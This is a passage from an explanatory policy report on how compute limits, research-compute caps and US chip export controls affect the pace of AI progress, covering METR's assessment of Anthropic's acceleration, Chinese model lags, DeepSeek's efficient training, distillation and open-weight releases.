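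| Yearly growth of training compute | Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency | Pace left after a freeze on training compute | Time to reach a milestone 12 months away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 6-fold | 53% | 23 months |
| 5-fold | 3.5-fold | 44% | 27 months |
| 2.2-fold | 6-fold | 69% | 17 months |

The formula leaves out the compute a model uses when it runs. Epoch AI compared reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with earlier models. On three of its four measures, the reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast, while there was no acceleration on the fourth. The change coincided with heavier use of reinforcement learning and inference compute. Some of what looks like algorithmic progress may therefore come from extra compute that the formula does not count.

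### What algorithmic research costs in compute

The 23-month figure assumes that algorithms keep improving at the old rate after compute stops growing. But researchers find better algorithms mostly by experiment, and experiments need chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how many chips they need by examining 36 innovations in pretraining, the main stage of training, that went into two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model for the paper that introduced it, and recorded how fast the hardware was.

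Some of the most important ideas needed little compute. The Transformer, the design behind most current language models, took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP in 2017, on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation, because they are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and a short test can confirm that they work. Such innovations may still need many chips at once. For example, work on ZeRO, a method for spreading a training run over many chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

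Excluding the nine innovations that used the least compute, however, the FLOP used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware grew about 2.1-fold. The computing power that a dollar buys grows only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers have also been spending more money.

Barnett then counted how many of the innovations researchers could still have made under a cap. Capping total operations at GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out about half, as would a cap of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are also unlikely to, since rival states already have enough hardware for this kind of research. If the trends continue, however, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level might slow progress. The remote-access rule's limit of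 about 758 H100s is a little lower, but many Chinese companies also have chips in China.

Half of the innovations may account for much more or much less than half of the progress, because some matter far more than others. Barnett's count also covers only published experiments, so it leaves out failed attempts, later tests at larger scale, and everything that companies such as OpenAI keep secret. OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments, which suggests that a handful of chips would not be enough. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would probably run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner, so they have probably used more compute than they needed.

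*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates innovations that depend on large amounts of compute from those that also help developers who have little. The second group includes FlashAttention, which speeds up the step in which a model relates the words of a text to one another, and RoPE, a way of representing the order of the words. These innovations improved models as much as up to 3.5 times more training compute would have. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a 3.5-fold gain equals about eight months of progress. But the most valuable innovations depended on large amounts of compute, so the paper predicts that export controls will slow AI progress without stopping it.

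### If research compute sets the pace

Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress depends on only one scarce input, the compute that researchers use for experiments (R). In their model, the growth rate of A is proportional to

R<sup>λ</sup> / A<sup>β</sup>

The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to extra research compute, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve. As A rises, its growth slows down unless R rises too. Growth can stay steady only if R<sup>λ</sup> rises exactly as fast as A<sup>β</sup>, which gives

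growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

The paper uses an earlier estimate for OpenAI that λ/β is about 0.95. At that value, algorithms improve almost as fast as research compute grows. If a government froze research compute, algorithms would keep improving for a while, but more and more slowly.

The paper measures capability by time horizon, which is how long a human takes to do the software tasks that an AI agent can complete half of the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that time horizon rises with effective compute to the power of 0.454, so a tenfold increase in effective compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. They conclude that the growth rate of time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of total research and training compute, so halving the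 growth rate of compute also halves that of time horizon.

One test of part of this theory used two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share nearly the same algorithms but differ in size, so comparing them shows the effect of compute by itself. On a logarithmic scale, time horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off among the largest models. The paper does not call this evidence decisive, since it comes from only two families.

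They then applied the model to OpenAI's forecast of its computing costs, in which growth slows from about 2028. An agent that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the old trend implies. Harder milestones would be delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the levelling off among the largest models is real, the delays would be longer still, with week-long tasks coming seven years late instead of two.

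The historical data cannot show that compute caused the progress, because OpenAI's staff and budget grew steadily along with its compute and its AI models' time horizons. The model also assumes there will be no software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster with no additional chips.

### Researchers in place of chips

A developer with too few chips could hire more researchers, who might choose experiments better or get more out of each one. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. If it is well above 1, a developer can make up for lost chips with more labour. If it is well below 1, extra researchers soon have no chips to test their ideas on. A common formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, sets the elasticity at exactly 1:

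speed of algorithmic progress ∝ labour<sup>a</sup> × research compute<sup>1−a</sup>

Even people who use this formula disagree about the weights. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues give research compute a weight of about 0.33, based on an earlier estimate for OpenAI. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses 0.45, taken from a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats the two inputs as about equally important. The table applies the formula to a developer that loses half of its research compute.

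| | Weight on research compute | Speed of algorithmic progress after the loss | Labour needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | 0.33 | 80% | 1.4 times as much |
| Tadepalli | 0.45 | 73% | 1.8 times as much |
| Cotra | 0.50 | 71% | 2 times as much |

These differences are small compared with the uncertainty about the elasticity. If it were zero, losing half of the research compute would halve the speed of progress, and adding labour would not make up for the loss.

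Estimates conflict partly because AI companies have used the same investment to buy chips and hire people at the same time, so the data contain few cases in which one input grew without the other. Estimates also depend on what analysts count as an experiment. If small experiments reliably predict how an idea will work in a large model, a fixed stock of chips can support research for years. If researchers have to test ideas at close to full size, the same stock supports fewer experiments each year as models grow. Barnett's finding that the compute per innovation rises 2.5-fold a year somewhat supports the second view, although researchers may also have used more compute simply because they had it.

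Past hiring also may not predict the effect of AI agents, which now do part of the research. Agents add labour without adding staff, but they run on chips, so a developer that uses them as researchers has less compute for experiments.

Adding human researchers to Whitfill and colleagues' model changes its forecast only a little. With staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth rate of compute lowers the growth rate of time horizon by 45% instead of 50%. By the same equation, freezing compute would lower it by about 90% in the long run. In the simple example, where algorithms improve at the same rate regardless of compute, a freeze lowers it by only 47%. Most of the disagreement about compute controls at the model layer is about which of these two figures is closer to the truth.

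### Who benefits when training gets cheaper

The calculations so far concern a single developer, but algorithmic progress also changes the capability gap between developers. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The paper describes an access effect, in which such savings let more developers afford a given capability, and a performance effect, in which a developer who spends the same amount as before gets a better model.

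If a leading developer and a smaller one with a tenth of its training compute use the same algorithms, which improve sixfold a year, and neither buys more chips, the smaller developer reaches the leader's present level after log 10 / log 6 = 1.3 years, or about 15 months. The leader advances by the same amount in that time, so it always reaches new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given capability with less compute (the access effect), so a law that sets a fixed compute threshold covers a shrinking share of capable models over time.

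In practice, leading AI companies have usually extended their advantage by spending more. AI companies' investment in compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest companies, which now keep many of their algorithms secret. Their lead shrinks where better performance stops being useful. For example, recognising handwritten digits has been a solved problem since the early 2000s, so a company gains little from a better model and others can catch up.

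A cap on the largest training runs would similarly reduce the leaders' advantage. The leader's compute would stop growing, while the smaller developer could keep adding chips until it reached the cap. If its compute grew fivefold a year, it would catch up in about 17 months. After that, the two would differ only in the quality of their algorithms. New capabilities would arrive later than without the cap, but the gap between the first developer to reach one and the second would be shorter. The paper treats that gap as the time governments and leading developers have to prepare defences, so a government that imposed a cap would have more time before a dangerous capability appears but less time after it.

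### Anthropic's faster progress since October 2025

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on how much a leading developer now depends on growing compute. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff interviewed Anthropic employees and worked with the company's internal data, including results for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considers 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible.

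The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR warned that the speed-up might apply only to tasks that a computer can grade, and that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress.

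The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current speed-up. METR guesses that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounts for about 80% of it. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that publishing this evidence would give other developers a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said that many of METR's conclusions match his own.

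The finding concerns only the change in speed, so training compute could have kept growing at its old rate and contributed as much progress as before, while all of the extra progress came from better algorithms. In the earlier example, doubling the pace means effective compute grows 900-fold a year (30 × 30) instead of 30-fold. If training compute still grows fivefold, algorithms must improve 180-fold a year instead of sixfold. That is 2.9 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, close to the 2.5 to 3 times that Cotra calculates. A literal 180-fold gain is hard to believe, and the figure depends on the assumed starting rates and on how well the index tracks effective compute.

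Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, estimates how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. If labour and research compute are equally important, and research compute grows no faster than before, labour must become four to nine times as productive for algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. She raises this to about 10 times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's employees put their own speed-up at around 12 times in informal polls, which METR treats as very weak evidence.

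Tadepalli disputes the assumption about research compute. Researchers who work several times faster have several times more ideas to test, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more chips. If research compute rose in proportion to labour, then with a weight of 0.45 it would account for 45% of the gain in algorithmic progress. Tadepalli concludes that AI explains less than half of the acceleration and that the evidence favours rules that restrict research compute. METR's statement about training compute does not settle this question, because a developer can give more chips to experiments while its final training runs grow no faster than before. The statement also does not refute the proportional model of Whitfill and colleagues, because that model counts experiments as well as training.

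### Capping training runs or total compute

A government could limit only the size of training runs. For a developer in Anthropic's position, such a limit would slow progress less now than it would have before. If algorithms improve 180-fold a year and training compute grows fivefold, freezing training compute leaves log 180 / log 900, or 76%, of the new pace. A milestone 12 months away would then take about 16 months, compared with 23 under the same freeze at the older rates. The developer would still progress about one and a half times as fast as it did before the acceleration.

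A cap on total compute would also cover experiments and the AI agents that help to run them. METR's finding is not evidence that such a cap would fail, because Anthropic's research sped up without one. Infobae reports that METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this conclusion. METR did not test in this assessment what would happen if compute stopped growing.

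How much a cap on total compute slows progress also depends on how the developer divides its compute. A company that uses about half of its compute to serve customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, could double its research compute under a cap by giving up most of its business. Using Tadepalli's weight, this would speed up algorithmic progress by about 37%. Few companies could afford to do this for long, but a company might shift some of its compute this way, so users could notice the cap before researchers did. Safety researchers would have to compete for the same chips.

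A quota on research compute would act more directly. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company cuts its capability research from 66% to 20% of its compute. If its experiments shrank in proportion and its labour stayed the same, its algorithmic progress would continue at about 58% of its former speed, again using Tadepalli's weight. To enforce such a quota, a government would need to know how companies divide their compute. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish how it divides its own, along with the share of its research that AI does and how well people oversee its agents. It expects these figures to change if developers agree to slow down together.

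## What happened to Chinese models under the chip controls

Chinese developers have worked under US chip controls for four years, long enough for analysts to look for an effect on their models. If the controls worked, Chinese models should lag further behind American ones than they would have without the controls, and the lag should grow after the rules tighten. If the controls failed because developers got the chips by other routes or found substitutes, the lag should be about the same as it would have been without them. If the controls backfired, the shortage should have pushed Chinese developers towards better algorithms or domestic chips sooner, leaving them closer to the United States or harder to restrict later.

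This natural experiment has no control group, because there is no way to observe how Chinese models would have developed without the controls. It also lacks a good baseline, because the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses to compare the two countries, starts in January 2023, three months after the first rule. Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's H800 until October 2023, so the early data reflect a fairly mild policy. A steady lag could fit any of the three outcomes, so the timing of changes in the lag and the differences between developers are more informative.

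### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI measures how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score on its index and finds how long ago the best American score was last at or below that level, counting scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from 4 to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, then 14 months old. Every model that led the index in those years was American.

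Epoch AI's more recent figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, which developers keep on their own servers. This roughly approximates a comparison of China and the United States, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026. Its *Open-weight models* gives a longer lag for cyber capabilities, 6–7 months in October 2026, when the best open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also called Zhipu).

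The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US Department of Commerce, has found a longer lag in general capability. Its method treats models like students who sit the same exam. The chance that a model solves a task depends on the model's capability θ and the task's difficulty δ:

chance of success = σ(θ − δ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, which is one half when a model's capability equals a task's difficulty. CAISI (2026) fitted this formula to 35 models on 16 benchmarks, weighting cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics equally. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260. That gap gives GPT-5.5 more than 12 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind and roughly level with GPT-5.

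Artificial Analysis, a private testing company, publishes an Intelligence Index that combines many benchmarks into one score. In April 2026, its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open models six points behind GPT-5.5 (54 to 60). In late November, the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 18 points (47 to 65), according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Days later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gave a gap of 11 to 12 points. Neither of these later gaps is comparable with April's, because Artificial Analysis changed the index's tests in between, and Chinese models do slightly worse on some of the new ones.

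The engineer Sebastian Raschka avoids this problem by using a fixed version of the company's Progress Index. For each open-weight model, he counts the days between its release and that of the first closed model that scored at least as high. Headtopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports lags of 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag then grows daily until the next open-weight release. By 3 December, 93 days had passed since a closed model first reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 337, and Fable 5.2 scored 368.

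Estimates for a single model can also differ a lot. *How far behind is open-source AI?* by yaroslavvb uses the Intelligence Index to find when a closed model first matched each record-setting open one. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* describes a separate estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute. The table shows each source's estimate of how far behind DeepSeek V4 Pro is.

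| Source | Tests | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index | 2.2 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its own study, which gives one range for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | A suite fixed in advance, partly non-public | About 8 months |

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from which tests the evaluators use. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen. In CAISI's evaluation, V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on a public mathematics test, with 97% against 100%, but scored 44% against 78% on a private programming test. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political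 agenda, and contrasts the widening gap CAISI found with the steady gap on the Intelligence Index. But CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and the independent study of 17 benchmarks found a similar lag on private tests. The longer estimates are probably closer to the truth for general capability.

Evaluators also disagree about whether the gap is closing. The UK institute found that the lag shrank from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, while CAISI found that the gap was growing. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, beat the newest American models in tests of front-end coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had reset the race overnight. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag no longer held, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi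 K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, by contrast, trailed the best American models in hacking tests. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tasks that involved attacking known flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so in about 20.

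### DeepSeek's efficient training runs

The best-known evidence against the controls is DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model built on V3 and released a month later. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips and reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

The total of 2.8 million chip-hours is plausible. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Over 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 10<sup>10</sup> chip-seconds, that is 3.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per chip per second, about a third of an H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers.

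DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covers only one successful training run. DeepSeek said that it excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips. These omissions are large. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that even MiniMax and Z.ai, which have far less compute than American companies, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Comparing the $5.6 million with an American company's annual budget therefore exaggerates the saving.

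Like DeepSeek, the Chinese startup 01.AI reported a low training cost. It said that it trained its Yi-Lightning model for $3 million, compared with an estimated $80–100 million for GPT-4, according to *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?* (Hampton, 2025).

Several of V3's design choices reduced the work for each chip or the traffic between chips.

- A mixture-of-experts design uses only some of a model's parameters for each piece of text. V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion at a time.
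- A method called multi-head latent attention compresses what the model stores about earlier parts of a text, so it needs less memory.
- V3 did much of its training with 8-bit numbers, which take half the space of 16-bit numbers and move between chips twice as fast.
- DeepSeek's engineers set aside some of each chip's processor cores to manage traffic between chips, and scheduled the traffic to overlap with calculation so that chips spent less time waiting.

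The last of these is the clearest response to the controls, because the H800's main weakness was its slow connections to other chips. The other three save money on any chip, so DeepSeek would have had reasons to use them even without the controls.

DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, which took little extra compute and brought the total to about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's comparable model, o1, used about ten times as much compute, but calls that figure a speculative guess.

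Some of this saving would have come with time, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given capability each year. On Epoch AI's index, an updated V3 scored 137 in March 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024 with perhaps eight times the training compute, although that estimate is also speculative. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, an eightfold saving takes log 8 / log 6 = 1.2 years, or about 14 months. DeepSeek took nine months and scored higher. By this rough comparison, it was at least five months ahead of the average trend, which is impressive but much less than the cost comparisons with GPT-4 suggest.

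The H800 was itself an advanced chip, so V3 and R1 don't show that developers can do without advanced chips. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies with far more chips could use those methods too. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, told The Cipher Brief that developers at the frontier need both efficiency and raw compute, and that neither can replace the other.

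DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, is weaker evidence that Chinese developers can manage with less advanced chips, since it appears to have been trained on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. However, CAISI found it cheaper to run than OpenAI's similarly capable GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more across the seven.

V5, which DeepSeek is reportedly training on Huawei's chips, will be a better test. The company is moving its software from Nvidia's programming tools to Huawei's, according to Tom's Hardware. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said that his company is training its next generation of Qwen models on its own chips, according to The Straits Times. In *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*, aicentral writes, without giving evidence, that Z.ai trained the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5 entirely on Huawei chips.

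### The delayed releases of late 2026

The first reports of delays came in late November 2026, a week after the remote-access rule took effect. They appeared in a Reuters story, which The Business Times published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Reuters attributes nearly all of the claims about delays to unnamed sources.

Two of these people said Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. The model has about 3 trillion parameters. One of them said the company had hoped to finish training and release it by the end of the year, but that the new rule could delay the launch to the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says GLM-5.4 performs as well as models with two to three trillion.

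The rule probably did not cause the original delay. Existing providers have until February 2027 to get a licence, so Z.ai may not have lost any rented chips by late November. One of the people blamed the delay partly on American companies' increasingly effective measures against distillation. The rule may still lengthen the delay.

Moonshot is more exposed to the rule because it trains its models on rented chips and prefers overseas providers. It has released a major model every six months, with Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person who knows its operations told Reuters that the company expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, and that chips available in China could not make up the difference. The person estimated that Kimi K4 could slip to around the middle of 2027.

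That forecast is for the worst case. BIS may license some data centres, and Moonshot is looking for chips to rent in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. But it has already dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to a report by The Information that Reuters cites. Sources inside an affected company may also have reasons to exaggerate the damage, such as wanting help from Beijing or a looser rule.

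The chip controls have affected companies that build products on AI models much less than model developers. Jia Zijian, founder of the education company Inspired AI, told the news agency AFP that the impact on these companies has been minimal because very few train their own models, and those that do don't need the most advanced chips. Delays in new models could still affect them later by holding up their switch to better ones.

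### Money, talent and stockpiles

The controls are one of several reasons why Chinese developers have less compute than their American rivals. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. A developer with a tenth of its rival's compute would be about eight months behind if its algorithms were equally good, which is close to the lag that Epoch AI and CAISI measure.

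But Chinese AI companies' much lower revenue could explain a large part of that shortfall. Nobody knows how to divide the shortfall between money and the controls. If the controls cut Chinese compute to a third and lack of money explains the rest, the controls account for log 3 / log 30 of a year, or about four months of the lag. Beijing has offset some of this lack of money. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that an $8 billion state fund helps support Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

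The American companies probably also have an advantage in talent. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. It thinks this helps explain why most Chinese AI researchers who go to US institutions stay there.

Stockpiles hide the effect of the controls. A rule can cut sales immediately but affect models only years later, when the old chips are too few or too slow for the next generation of models. Hampton describes an early sign of scarcity. Around the time OpenAI showed its video generator Sora in 2024, a Chinese lab was developing similar techniques but lacked the computing power to apply them to clips longer than a few seconds.

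### Distillation as a substitute for compute

Distillation saves compute because the stronger model's developer has already used the compute needed to find out how to produce good answers, and the weaker model learns from those answers.

It is uncertain how much compute distillation saves. Researchers have distilled R1 into Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI calculates that this improved scores on one science benchmark as much as using several times the pretraining compute would have, and on a mathematics benchmark as much as using orders of magnitude more. The gains are probably this large because the tests are narrow. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the saving across a broad set of abilities is several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold compute gap but not close it.

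A much smaller model can't store all of the stronger model's knowledge through distillation. In the Qwen2.5 experiment, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 73% on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 80%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 29%. Distilled models may also do well on the tests their developers had in mind but worse on other tasks. A model generally still needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task.

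With effective compute growing 30-fold a year, a threefold saving equals about four months of growth and a sixfold saving about six. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be about seven months further behind without distillation and the reuse of proven methods. That is slightly higher, which makes sense because it also includes copying published ideas.

Anthropic and OpenAI, both American companies, say they are trying to detect and block distillation of their models. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI has made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance, which it attributes to changes in the model's architecture. But one of Reuters' unnamed sources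 said the safeguards have slowed Moonshot's development, and that the company has begun to distil from Google's and Meta's models instead.

These safeguards against distillation tightened in the same months as the chip rules, so either could be the cause of a growing lag in 2027. Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, suggested to the American broadcaster VOA that the two could be told apart by which releases slow. Limits on distillation mainly affect post-training, which refines how a model performs particular tasks, so they should slow the smaller releases between flagships first. Limits on compute mainly affect the large pretraining runs that flagships need.

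Recent releases partly fit this distinction. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only three months after K3 and is a post-trained version of it, as Franzen (2026) explains in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. GLM-5.4 also builds on an existing model. Developers can keep releasing such updates for a while with few new chips if they have good training data. GLM-5.5 fits less neatly, since it is a flagship that safeguards against distillation reportedly delayed. But a flagship also needs post-training, so a shortage of data can delay it even after the large training run has finished.

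### A preserved lead or faster self-reliance

Supporters of the controls can point out that every leading model through 2025 was American and that China's lag has persisted. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security told The Cipher Brief that China will probably remain a fast follower if the United States keeps its advantage in computing power. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and because Chinese chip production is hard to expand quickly. Rasser sees the controls as a way to gain time. He concedes that a China with its own chip industry is more likely to achieve a strategic surprise, but thinks the United States could not have kept China dependent on its technology indefinitely.

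Critics respond that the controls give Chinese companies a reason to build what the United States refuses to sell them. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba told investors in November 2026 that they expect Chinese developers to rely increasingly on domestic chips, according to The Straits Times. Zhang Yi, who founded the research firm iiMedia, expects the shift to become irreversible once Chinese hardware and software work well together. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said that a network of more than 2,000 Chinese companies aims to make the country over 70% self-sufficient in chips by 2028. Rasser says that date is not credible for the most advanced chips.

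Both readings can be right, since a country may fall behind now and become harder to restrict later. Chan expects a wider performance gap in the near term and a Chinese industry less dependent on foreign supply over time. The controls may also be only partly responsible for China's self-reliance. The Cipher Brief cites an industry estimate that Chinese government spending on chips will exceed $150 billion between 2014 and 2030, and that spending began eight years before the first US rule. Beijing's advice to companies not to buy the H200 also suggests that the government wanted self-reliance even when American chips were available.

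Chan's main test is how well models perform when developers train them entirely on Chinese chips. If V5 or the next Qwen comes within a few months of the best American models on private benchmarks, the controls will have lost much of their power to limit training. If these models arrive late, or developers have to make them much smaller than planned, the shortage is still holding China back.

Comparing developers would help isolate the effect of the November rule. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while other Chinese developers combine Nvidia chips with domestic ones. Safeguards against distillation affect both groups, so if Moonshot's flagship models fall behind after February 2027 while DeepSeek's keep pace, lost compute is a more likely cause than the safeguards. Triolo calls 2027 a critical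 year because it should become clear whether Huawei's systems can run long training jobs reliably.

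## Whether chip controls encouraged open-weight models

The chip controls may be one reason the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American ones closed. If so, the controls have affected not only China's access to hardware but also how developers release models and what people in other countries build with them. This effect is plausible, but the evidence that it happened is weak.

### Why a developer short of chips might publish

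In July 2026, Moonshot ran short of compute to serve its users and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Krywko reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026). It still planned to publish the model's weights within days, which would let any company with enough chips run K3 for its own customers. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Krywko that publishing the weights lets the model run on computing capacity that others have already paid for, and that Moonshot can still sell access to its own copy.

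Developers that publish their models also benefit from outsiders' research. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 189 official American and Chinese models with 1,792 versions that outsiders had adapted from such models. In every size class, the best outside version repeatedly matched or beat the official one, and the advantage was largest for small models. The comparison favours the outsiders, since it picks the best of many attempts. Still, a developer with few chips benefits from experiments that others run on their own chips. Chinese developers also reuse one another's published work, and Kai-Fu Lee, who founded 01.AI, has compared them to a study group.

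Finally, nobody can cut off a user who already holds a model's weights. This matters to Chinese companies because the US government can restrict American models as well as American chips. It briefly banned overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, according to Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google* (2026). Holding the weights also matters to foreign customers, who might hesitate to depend on a Chinese supplier that could lose its chips.

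*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) rejects the idea that Chinese companies publish their models mainly because they lack inference compute. It cites reports of idle capacity at Chinese cloud providers. It also notes that Alibaba, which has more chips than any other Chinese AI company, publishes the most models, and that Meta published its Llama models without facing export controls. It favors other explanations, including low training costs, national prestige and a wish to undercut American companies' prices.

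The argument about idle capacity is hard to reconcile with Moonshot's pause, since one company's spare chips do not automatically help another. The argument about Alibaba is better, but it shows only that a company can have other reasons to publish model weights. Alibaba sells cloud services, and developers who start with a free Qwen model may later rent Alibaba's computers. Moonshot has no comparable cloud business, so a chip shortage could matter more to its decision.

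Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said in March 2024 that a company with a leading model would probably be irrational to publish it, and that companies that were behind were more likely to do so. He held this view 17 months after the chip controls began. Moonshot published Kimi K2 in July 2025, six months after DeepSeek's R1 showed how much attention an open model could attract. DeepSeek's success looks like the more immediate cause of Moonshot's decision. The controls may still have contributed indirectly by helping to keep Chinese developers behind, where Yang thought publishing made sense.

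### What Jin and colleagues measured

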